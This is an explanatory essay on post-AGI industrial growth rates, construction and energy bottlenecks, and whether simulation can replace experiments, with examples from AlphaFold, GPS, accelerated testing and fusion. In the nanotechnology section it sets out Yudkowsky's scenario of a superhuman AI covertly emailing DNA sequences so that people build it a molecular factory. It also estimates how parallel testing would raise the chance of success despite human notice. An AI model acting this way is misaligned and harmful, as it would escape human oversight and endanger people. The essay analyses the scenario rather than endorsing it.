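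The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. Suppose, for example, that a factory machine can make two machines a year, but needs a power plant that takes as much factory output to build as one machine. Together they are worth two machines and produce two machines' worth of equipment a year, some of which must be new power plants. The economy therefore grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year and doubles every 0.69 years. If power plants took half as much output to build, the pair would be worth 1.5 machines and the doubling time would fall to 0.52 years.

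With hundreds of industries the condition is

x = A·x + D·x + λ·B·x

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of that output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs. All output goes back into production, and people consume none of it. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate λ with nothing left over. This λ is the von Neumann growth rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

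Binder solved this equation for about 400 industries with 2017 data, assuming that robots and computers do all the work and that no other technology improves. The table gives the resulting doubling time in months. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| Complication added | Factories used as much as today | Day and night, with maintenance stops | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: robots and computers are free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
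| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings take 6 months on average to come into use, equipment 1 month | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume around half of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference to the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, which it would earn back in six weeks by doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, an economy whose factories ran day and night would still double in about 18 months, before accounting for the later complications in the table.

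The fastest-growing economy would devote about 20% of its output to construction, compared with 5% today, and 17% to machinery, compared with 1%. It would produce hardly any consumer goods.

The estimate is cautious in one respect because it uses 2017 methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive and machines had to last. Binder later let each industry use any method that exists now or that American industry used in the past. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people per tonne than a modern one but needed less machinery, which suits an economy with cheap robot workers. Short-lived equipment suits such an economy too. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its life. With such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

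A fully automated economy would need robots that can do all the work in mines, factories and building sites. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such robots would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could also operate a machine. He adds that remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the hardware has long been good enough when a person controls it. This argument is reasonable for single machines but weaker for a whole supply chain, since nobody has yet automated one from mine to finished machine.

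### What delay does to exponential growth

The previous estimates allow for building time in one row of a table, but its effect changes with the speed of growth. Let K be the stock of machines and P the payback time, the time a machine needs to produce as much as was used to build it. The stock then yields K/P new machines a year. If each one starts work only after a lag L, the machines that start today came from the smaller stock of L years ago:

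dK/dt = K(t − L)/P

Steady growth at rate λ means that the stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−λL) at that time. Substituting this gives

λ = exp(−λL)/P

The unknown λ appears on both sides of the equation, so solving it takes a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator. The table shows the resulting doubling times.

| Lag | Payback time of 1 year | Payback time of 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.07 years |
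| 3 months | 0.85 years | 0.18 years |
| 1 year | 1.22 years | 0.40 years |
| 2 years | 1.63 years | 0.63 years |

With a payback time of a year, a three-month lag slows doubling slightly, and a two-year lag slows it by a factor of 2.4. With a payback time of five weeks, the same two-year lag slows it by a factor of nine. If machines become ten times more productive, which cuts the payback time from a year to five weeks, growth speeds up tenfold with no lag but only 2.6 times with a two-year lag.

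Construction time matters for Forethought's extrapolation, in which falling costs drive the doubling time down to hours. A thousandfold drop in costs would cut a one-year payback time to about nine hours. But if new factories still took three months to come into use, the economy would double about every 15 days. Doubling in days therefore requires much faster construction as well as much cheaper machines.

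Binder sets the lag at about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. The first materials in a six-month project wait six months, and the last hardly wait at all. He thinks robot crews working day and night could put up most structures in three to six months, close to Tesla's record in Shanghai. He leaves out the years that orders spend in queues for transformers and turbines, reasoning that queues result from a shortage of capacity, not from the time the work takes. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its suppliers, but it leaves open how long the expansion takes.

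### From today's economy to the fastest one

Companies cannot simply switch to the fastest-growing mix of industries, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of the change. Investors put a fraction s of national output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate λ. If producing a dollar a year takes k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the whole existing economy after

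t = ln(1 + λ·k/s)/λ

With λ = 0.6 a year and k = 3, the automated sector catches up in 4.5 years if investors put in 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less therefore delays the catch-up by only eight years, because the automated sector grows exponentially.

Binder then modelled 71 industries, with people consuming at least as much as they do now. The best plan invests first in machinery, metals and construction, whatever the planner eventually wants to make. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a motorway. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest among the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment, so Binder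 uses them as a measure of the whole economy.

| Conditions, with factories running day and night | Utilities double after | Utilities quadruple after |
|---|---|---|
| No lag, all growth reinvested | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One-year lag, 30% of output saved | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because at that rate the machine-building industries are already expanding as fast as they can. Scrapping offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, since most buildings are in use and a house contains little that a factory needs.

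In this model, the first doubling would start on the day robots could do everything. Binder mentions that investors might hesitate at first and that early robot builders would be slower than later ones. But companies will probably have built many more robots and data centres before then, which would shorten the transition.

### How fast could an energy system copy itself?

Binder next asked how far better technology could shorten the doubling time, and focused on energy because every physical process uses it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it needs at least about seven days to double, even if it uses no energy for anything else.

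Present equipment is far slower. With today's methods, a power industry built on large solar farms takes 1.6 years to make back everything that goes into it, longer than any other industry Binder examined. An American economy powered by it would double in about 17 months at best.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making materials. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating a mole of Fe₂O₃ into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules. A mole yields 0.112 kilograms of iron, so the minimum is

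0.742/0.112 ≈ 6.6 MJ per kilogram

The best steel and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Better chemistry can therefore save little energy, but using less material can save much more.

Binder's design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lies on the ground, held down by steel staples. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that absorbs light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel is built to last one year instead of 25. At a sunny site it receives 200 watts per square metre on average over day and night. It converts a quarter of this to electricity, and dirt, heat and wiring take a fifth of that, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, so the panel repays its own energy in

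4,100,000/40 ≈ 100,000 seconds

or a little over a day.

A working system also needs cables, converters, pylons and batteries. Because iron ore is almost free, the batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust again. The table gives the payback for a system that supplies power day and night at the end of a 1,000-kilometre line. The payback for its panels is longer than in the calculation above because the system needs extra panels to cover losses.

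| Part of the system | Payback with today's energy use in making materials | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and pylons | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The factories that make the parts take energy to build too. An ordinary factory spreads that energy over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate λ, however, the average factory is only 1/λ old, so each unit of output has to carry more of it. Binder worked through 36 processes, from smelting aluminium to making the chips inside the converters, and found that with λ measured per day, the payback time in days becomes

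P = 10.4 + 154·λ

Since the growth rate λ can be at most 1/P, the limit satisfies 154·λ² + 10.4·λ = 1. This gives λ = 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to process materials, build the factories and heat their furnaces raises the doubling time to about 16 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, the doubling time without these delays would be 32 days instead of 13.

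These are limits for one part of the economy. Binder assumes unlimited robot labour, factories built close to one another, and no time lost to permits or queues. Some of the technology doesn't exist at scale. For example, a catalyst that has to last a year in the batteries has so far worked for only hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude estimated how heavy each factory would be and how long it would take to build, so those figures come from calculation, not from working plants. Binder also leaves out most uses of the electricity. If energy were free today, the fastest possible growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would limit it.

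Growth at this speed would also be brief. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. At 16 days per doubling, a system that started at that size would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. By then it would have used up known reserves of iodine and caesium, which both go into the perovskite. Iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible. After four and a half months the panels would cover all the land on Earth. By this calculation, energy need not stop an economy from doubling every few weeks for a while.

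### Could chip factories keep up?

Every robot and AI worker needs computer chips, and chip factories are among the slowest and most complicated things to build. SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association, forecast that world chipmaking capacity would grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, a rate that would double it in about ten years. The most advanced part of the industry grows about twice as fast.

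*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by someone who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It estimates that growth in advanced chip production would rise only from 14% a year to about 17% or 18%, which would cut the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. This is expert judgement, and the writer calls it a guess. It assumes that people still do the physical work, so it applies to the years before capable robots exist and doesn't contradict Binder's estimate for an economy that has them.

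Binder has replied to readers who expect chips to be the main limit even after that. He says chipmaking is a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so planners can make up for its long lead times by building more chipmaking capacity. The lag formula shows why this could work. If a chip factory takes two years to come into use and the economy grows at 0.6 a year, planners must commit exp(0.6·2) ≈ 3.3 times as much to chip factories as they would without the lag. If chip factories would otherwise be 1% of all equipment, this would raise the total by only 2.3%.

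The reply works only once growth is under way. At the start, no budget can bring the first new factories into use before the two years are up, so the earliest robots would have to run on chips from existing factories. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. Replacing the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would then take about ten million chips. But plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If replacing each worker took 1,000 times as much computing, the total would be ten billion chips. Binder agrees that costs that high could slow growth a lot, though he expects them to fall quickly. He also concedes that his tables might not show a chip shortage, because the 71-industry version groups chips with other electronics.

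Chips are an example of a wider gap in the calculations. Binder can work out the energy in a steel pylon from first principles, but vehicles, robots and chips come from much longer supply chains. He thinks it plausible that these would limit growth more than energy does. An input-output table records what such products cost, but not whether only one company in the world can make a particular part.

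### Minerals, customers and jobs that need people

Resource limits look less serious for metals than for fuel. Binder recalculated the growth rate assuming that mines need more equipment per tonne, as they would with poorer ores. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, an economy that runs its factories day and night would take only about a week longer to double. He expects a two- to threefold rise over the first several doublings. A tenfold rise across all mining, including oil and gas, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 26. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. An economy that switched to nuclear power, or to solar power with four-hour batteries, would double in about 17 or 18 months at the costs expected for 2030, not counting construction lags. The solar figure is probably too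 short, because four hours of storage would not carry a grid through the night.

Forethought also expects people to work around shortages, as they have in the past through better mining, greater efficiency and substitutes. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the supply of land limited growth for most of history. The past two centuries support Forethought's view, but they contain no example of industry doubling every year.

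Another reader asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Part of the answer is that factories in the fastest-growing economy make very few cars and mostly sell to other factories, so the economy can keep growing as long as its owners want more capacity. Binder argues that governments would want it for weapons and companies for market share. If two countries start with equal production and one begins doubling its economy every year two years before the other, it ends up with four times the other's production. He also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that depends on rivalry, or on wants that people don't yet have.

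Some jobs might also resist automation and become weak links. Binder argues that people who lose their other work could move to those jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and he expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then. This works if most people can learn those tasks and the workers live near them. Shop assistants, for example, would need years of training before they could repair the machines that make advanced chips.

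The calculation also does not show whether people would choose such growth. Binder thinks regulation could delay it but is unlikely to stop it, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

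## When can simulation or a different method remove the wait?

Engineers usually learn whether a design works by building it and watching what happens. They can sometimes avoid that wait by calculating the result or running a quicker test. In other cases, a different method can reach the same goal. For example, reflecting sunlight would cool the planet without the wait for carbon removal.

### Six substitutes for an experiment

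Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not invent things a thousand times faster. They reason, as in Amdahl's law, that faster thinking does not shorten the wait for results.

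Some writers think the real limit is weaker than the law suggests, because a good thinker can often replace an experiment with something quicker. They list six ways to do this, each with at least one real example.

| Substitute | Example | What still took time |
|---|---|---|
| Reread old data | Einstein explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured | Nearly two centuries of observations |
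| Find a faster test | Chip makers heat chips to learn how they would last for about ten years | Six weeks of heating |
| Run many cheap tests in parallel | Laboratories read each stretch of human DNA several times | Running the machines |
| Ask several questions in one test | A 1988 trial tested two heart attack treatments at once | Five weeks of follow-up for each patient |
| Build faster instruments | Automatic machines took over the reading of DNA | Developing and building the machines |
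| Make a design that works whichever theory is true | The first GPS satellite carried a correction that controllers could switch on | About 20 days of measurements in orbit |

Cheap tests in parallel work well when their errors are independent. If a machine misreads a DNA letter 1% of the time, the majority of three independent readings is wrong at most 0.03% of the time. Repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. A thousand tests of a drug in mice all have the same weakness, because mice may respond to the drug differently than people do.

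The 1988 ISIS-2 trial shows how one test can answer two questions. Doctors gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. Every patient counted towards both comparisons, and each drug cut deaths by roughly a quarter. This design removed the need for a second trial, but it didn't make the first one shorter.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building faster instruments, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug a researcher wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio. Neither tool exists, and developing either would require ordinary experiments.

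People already plan more carefully when tests are expensive. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, while the builders of a space probe check everything before launch and pack in as many instruments as they can. This gets more out of each flight but doesn't shorten it. The New Horizons probe took nine and a half years to reach Pluto.

### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of people removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. By their account, planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment.

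The fast period came a little earlier. By June 2000 the project had a draft covering about 90% of the genome, and it then spent almost three years filling gaps and correcting mistakes. Even the 2003 version left out about 8%, mostly long repetitive sequences. Other scientists finished those in 2022, with machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

The work sped up so much because it was slow accumulation that laboratories could divide among hundreds of machines. Nobody had to read one piece of the genome before starting on the next, and each new generation of machines read faster. The project is therefore good evidence that people can shorten a long job when instruments set its pace, but weak evidence about the years before a disease appears in a trial, because a better machine doesn't make the disease appear sooner.

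### Did general relativity have to wait for an eclipse?

Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity as a bending of space and time. It predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun changes direction slightly, which astronomers could check only during a total eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until 1919, but that this didn't hold up real progress because careful thinkers could already tell from old data that it was right.

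The old data concerned Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by more than 500 arcseconds a century because of the pull of other planets (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that it shifted about 38 arcseconds a century more than that. He relied on Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun between 1661 and 1848, according to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011). By 1915 the estimate of the gap was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. That November, Einstein showed that his new theory accounted for 43.

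That was strong evidence because he had no adjustable number to make the answer fit. It was also fast because he needed no new observations. But he could finish the calculation in days only because astronomers had spent nearly two centuries recording the planet's position, and even a brilliant physicist in 1660 would not have had those records.

According to *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had also tried the same test on an earlier version of his theory in 1913 and found that it gave only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept working on that version for two more years. A better reasoner might have taken the mismatch more seriously, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that existing data often holds more than people get out of it.

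The eight years from 1911 to 1919 are less useful as an example of waiting for an experiment, because the theory was unfinished for more than half of them. In 1911, Einstein predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.875 arcseconds. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) explains that he realised only in November 1915, with the full theory in hand, that the bending should be twice as large. Astronomers who went to Brazil for an eclipse in 1912 saw only storm clouds, which *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) calls fortunate for Einstein. Expeditions to the Crimea in 1914 also failed, because of war and more clouds. The successful eclipse measurement came three and a half years after the theory was complete.

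Yudkowsky and Soares suggest quicker tests that a more capable civilisation could have used, such as comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground, which they say takes less than a day. The calculation supports them, since a clock in a GPS orbit gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, which a good atomic clock can easily detect. But the test needs rockets and atomic clocks, which each took decades of other work to develop.

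The slowing of clocks by gravity shows how long instruments can take. Einstein first described the effect in 1907 and suggested in 1911 that astronomers look for it in sunlight. They argued into the 1930s over whether they had seen it. The first widely accepted measurement came in 1959–60, according to the historian Kaiser (2026), in *Secret Clocks*. Two Harvard physicists compared gamma rays at the top and bottom of a 22-metre tower, where the expected difference is

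g·h/c² = 9.8·22/(3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

The experiment used a nuclear physics discovery made only about two years earlier. Greater intelligence might have led to that discovery decades sooner, but only through other experiments.

### Building for both answers

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the designers of GPS put two clocks on the satellites, only one of which allowed for relativity. Kaiser describes a simpler arrangement, in which the programme's first satellite, launched in June 1977, carried a caesium clock and a switch that let controllers turn on the relativity correction by radio if the clock needed it. The engineers included the switch because some of them doubted that relativity mattered to a practical system.

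Neil Ashby's *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that controllers first let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days. It ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with a theoretical prediction of 446.5, and they then turned the correction on. Because the correction could be switched on later, the launch went ahead before the argument was settled, and the argument did not delay the project.

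This took little extra work because only one number was uncertain. With many open questions, the number of combinations to prepare for grows as quickly as it does for a team that runs every possible later trial at once. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a design that works whatever the answers are, though such a design is usually heavier or performs worse.

### How AlphaFold replaced laboratory work

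Protein structure prediction is a clear case of computing replacing an experiment. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, biologists usually had to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays through it, which could take months or years. Some proteins never formed good crystals. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts the shape in minutes or hours from the order of the amino acids. Biologists can now look up predictions for 200 million proteins.

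AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from examples instead of simulating how proteins fold. This was possible partly because biologists had deposited their results in a public collection, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures in a standard format. DNA sequencing had also revealed related proteins in many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are close together.

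The field also had a clear test of success. Every two years since 1994, organisers had asked research groups to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Nobody could tune a method to the answers, and everyone could see which ideas worked. *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology* calls AlphaFold the culmination of several decades of effort. AlphaFold took a few years to develop and relied on measurements made over about fifty years.

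AlphaFold mainly replaced skilled labour and trial and error. Most proteins fold in well under a minute, and the delay in finding their structures came from purifying the protein, growing the crystal and interpreting the result. A drug trial is different because the process that researchers want to observe is itself slow.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with X-ray data for 102 proteins to see how much still has to be determined in the laboratory. As a baseline, they used pairs of crystals of the same protein, because a protein's shape differs slightly from one crystal form to another. They measured distances in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

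| | AlphaFold prediction against experiment | Two crystal forms of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference in the position of the chain | 1.0 ångström | 0.6 ångström |
| Side groups that clearly conflict with the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

The side groups matter because drugs attach to them. AlphaFold's confidence score helps, but about one in ten of the amino acids it rated most reliable was still more than 2 ångströms out of place. Only 36% of amino acids in human proteins reached that rating. The version that Terwilliger and colleagues tested also did not account for the drugs and other small molecules that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, includes them. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment.

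Predictions also speed up X-ray crystallography experiments. X-ray data gives the brightness of each diffraction spot but not all the information needed to work out the protein's shape, so crystallographers start from a rough model of a similar protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold has supplied that model in cases where every known structure had failed.

### Ageing a product in an oven

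Engineers often have only months to test whether a part will last for years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 to 15 years.

The easiest way to shorten the wait is to remove idle time. A washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week will wear out in about 10 months at 16 loads a day, provided that constant use doesn't damage it in some new way.

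A part that is always in use has no idle time to remove, but heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that wear it out. The Arrhenius formula, which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found in the 1880s, gives the reaction rate at a temperature T in kelvin:

rate = A·exp(−E/(k·T))

Here A is a constant, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need before they can react. The higher E is, the more strongly heat speeds up the reaction. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

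AF = exp[(E/k)·(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C, or 328 kelvin, and engineers test it at 125°C, or 398 kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, E/k is 8,123 and the factor is

AF = exp[8,123·(0.003047 − 0.002512)] ≈ 78

A test of 1,000 hours (six weeks) is then equivalent to about 78,000 hours (nearly nine years). Chip makers routinely use this calculation. Analog Devices' *Details of reliability calculations* gives a factor of 77 for the same temperatures and treats 1,000 hours as equivalent to ten years.

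The result depends heavily on the activation energy, which varies with the cause of failure. The table shows how much normal use the same six-week test represents at different activation energies.

| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration factor | Normal use that 1,000 hours of testing represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 | 269 | 31 years |

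Accelerated testing can mislead because most products can fail in more than one way. Suppose a chip has one weakness with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and another with 0.3 eV that will destroy it after two years of normal use. The test covers nearly nine years of the first kind of damage but only nine months of the second, so the chip passes, and engineers who rely only on the test get no warning of the failure.

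Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A hen's egg hatches after three weeks at about 38°C, but at 80°C it cooks. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent heavily to remove a fault caused only by the high stress of the test. They also quote an engineer's warning that acceleration factors of about 10 are reasonable, while much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Chip makers can defend a factor of 77 better than most, because they have decades of records from chips in use.

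Accelerated tests can miss failures when they leave out something that matters, as happened with solar panels. In the early 2010s, manufacturers covered the backs of many panels with a plastic called polyamide. It passed the standard accelerated tests, and companies installed roughly 40 million of these panels, with at least 12 gigawatts of capacity. After several years outdoors, the plastic cracked right through, which made the panels dangerous.

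*Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* explains that the standard tests lacked the right combination or sequence of stresses to reproduce the cracks found in solar panel backsheets. Researchers later reproduced the cracks in the laboratory by combining stresses or applying them one after another, but by then they knew from panels in the field what kind of failure to look for. A cleverer engineer might have tried more combinations from the start, but would still have had to guess which ones the weather would produce.

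### What a simulation needs

A simulation can replace an experiment only if people know the rules that govern the system, have enough computing power to apply them, and know enough about the particular thing they are simulating. Chemistry meets the first requirement almost perfectly. Since the 1920s, physicists have known the equation for how electrons behave in ordinary matter, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems.

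Take the smallest unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, with 28 electrons in all. To describe one electron on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes 10³ numbers. Because the electrons affect one another, describing all 28 together takes

(10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones cost more. The table compares two common kinds, on the assumption that the cheaper one handles 100 electrons in a minute.

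| Number of electrons | Cheaper method (cost grows as N³) | More accurate method (cost grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

With the more accurate method, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 32 times as many electrons. When physicists used the best-known version of this method to calculate diamond's band gap, which determines the colours of light it absorbs, the result was off by about 8%. The method that needs less computation often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two.

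Better ideas can change these figures. Physicists have already found versions of the accurate method whose computing time grows only as N³, and machine-learning models can approximate the results of a long calculation with a tiny fraction of the computation. But a model trained on calculations inherits their errors, and no one has shown how far better approximations can go, so any confident prediction about whether superior intelligence will solve the problem is a guess about mathematics.

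Some missing information can only be obtained by measurement. For example, the electrical behaviour of a block of silicon depends on tiny amounts of impurities, so a perfect simulation of pure silicon cannot predict it.

The dispute over simulation is sharpest in nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. Someone mixes the proteins, which assemble into a microscopic factory that builds better ones. To do this without tests, the AI would have to predict how the proteins behave together, how the first factory works and what it can build, which is much harder than predicting the shape of a single protein.

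Suppose such a plan has four stages, and each has a 50% chance of working first time. The chance that all four do is about 6%. If the AI can instead test 20 versions of each stage at once, and each version has a 20% chance of working, at least one will work in 99% of cases, so all four stages succeed about 95% of the time. Imperfect simulation can therefore be enough if the AI can test many versions at once, but the plan then takes four rounds of laboratory work, and each round gives people another chance to notice.

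A designer also doesn't need to predict everything. Engineers build reliable bridges without calculating what every atom does, because they choose shapes and materials whose behaviour they understand and add a margin of safety. An AI could likewise look for molecular machines that are unusually easy to predict, though nobody knows whether any of them would be useful.

### When a workaround is likely

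These cases suggest that a workaround is likely when people know the rules that govern the process or have many measured examples, have enough computing power, and can quickly check whether a prediction was right. The new case must also resemble the ones on which they tested the method, because a simulation that is accurate under one set of conditions may fail under another.

Aircraft wings at cruising speed meet these conditions. Engineers have known the equations of airflow since the 19th century, and although they cannot solve them in full detail for a whole aircraft, they have learned from decades of measurements which simplifications work. They can check a prediction in a wind tunnel within days. Boeing is widely reported to have tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, around 1980, and only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. Simulation had ruled out most of the other designs.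 Simulation is less reliable near a stall, when the air breaks away from the wing, and Boeing still spent about 20 months on flight tests before regulators approved the 787.

Simulation could not replace experiments in laboratory nuclear fusion. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target the size of a pencil eraser. This produces X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen to many times the density of lead, so that it releases energy as the Sun does. The scientists knew the basic physics and had some of the fastest computers in the world, and their simulations indicated that the design should work. By the end of September 2012, they aimed to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, but the experiments fell far short.

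No laboratory had ever crushed fuel that hard, so the scientists could not check their simulations under those conditions beforehand. Small details turned out to matter a great deal, including the thin plastic film that held the capsule and the narrow tube used to fill it. The scientists fired the lasers for another ten years, using the results to correct the simulations and improve the targets, and succeeded in December 2022.

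## Why do fast and slow forecasts of AI's effects disagree?

In fast forecasts, advanced AI speeds up change in the physical world many times over within years, while in slow forecasts it does so only modestly, or over decades. People on both sides know that drug trials and chip factories take time. Amodei, who expects a century of progress in biology within five to ten years, accepts that some experiments cannot be hurried. The two sides disagree about how much these steps slow everything else, and about how many of them AI will let people skip.

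### Growth models with full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* whether AI could make economies grow about ten times faster than rich countries do now. They call growth explosive when annual world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak.

Their main argument starts from the supply of workers. In standard growth models, more workers produce more ideas and ideas raise output, but extra output doesn't create extra people. If AI can do all human work, extra output can buy more AI workers, who produce still more output, as in an industrial explosion. Past estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find imply that growth accelerates if doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%, with technology unchanged. Doubling every input would normally double output, but the gain is smaller if land or another input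 can't be increased.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. In a simple model with American figures for workers and capital, output grows by more than 30% a year when

c ≤ 150,000·s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that people invest. Using one estimate of the human brain's computing power and 2023 chip prices, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. At that cost, people would need to invest a fifth of output, an ordinary rate. If matching the brain took ten times as much computing, they would have to invest everything. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, though, so a high cost would probably delay such growth rather than prevent it.

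Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years lower the growth rate only slightly, but the lag formula for a self-copying economy gives a larger effect. If every machine took two years to come into use, growth of 35% a year would fall to about 22%, which no longer counts as explosive.

They also examine nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen. The table gives six of them.

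| Why growth might stay slower | Main reply |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Rivalry makes a lasting worldwide restriction hard to keep up |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow many times over first |
| Some tasks take much longer to automate | A delay of 30 to 40 years is the longest that seems plausible |
| People cannot trust AI to work unsupervised | This blocks explosive growth only if people must keep a large share of tasks |
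| New ideas become too hard to find | Cheap AI workers could drive growth without them |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in these statistics have usually been small |

Erdil and Besiroglu think a shortage of ideas is very unlikely to block explosive growth, and that each of the other five reasons is unlikely to. The remaining reasons are that people may prefer goods and services made by people, that computers and the internet did not speed up growth, and that physical limits must eventually cap output. Several of the nine depend on how easily one task can substitute for another, so if one of these is right, the others are more likely to be right too. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

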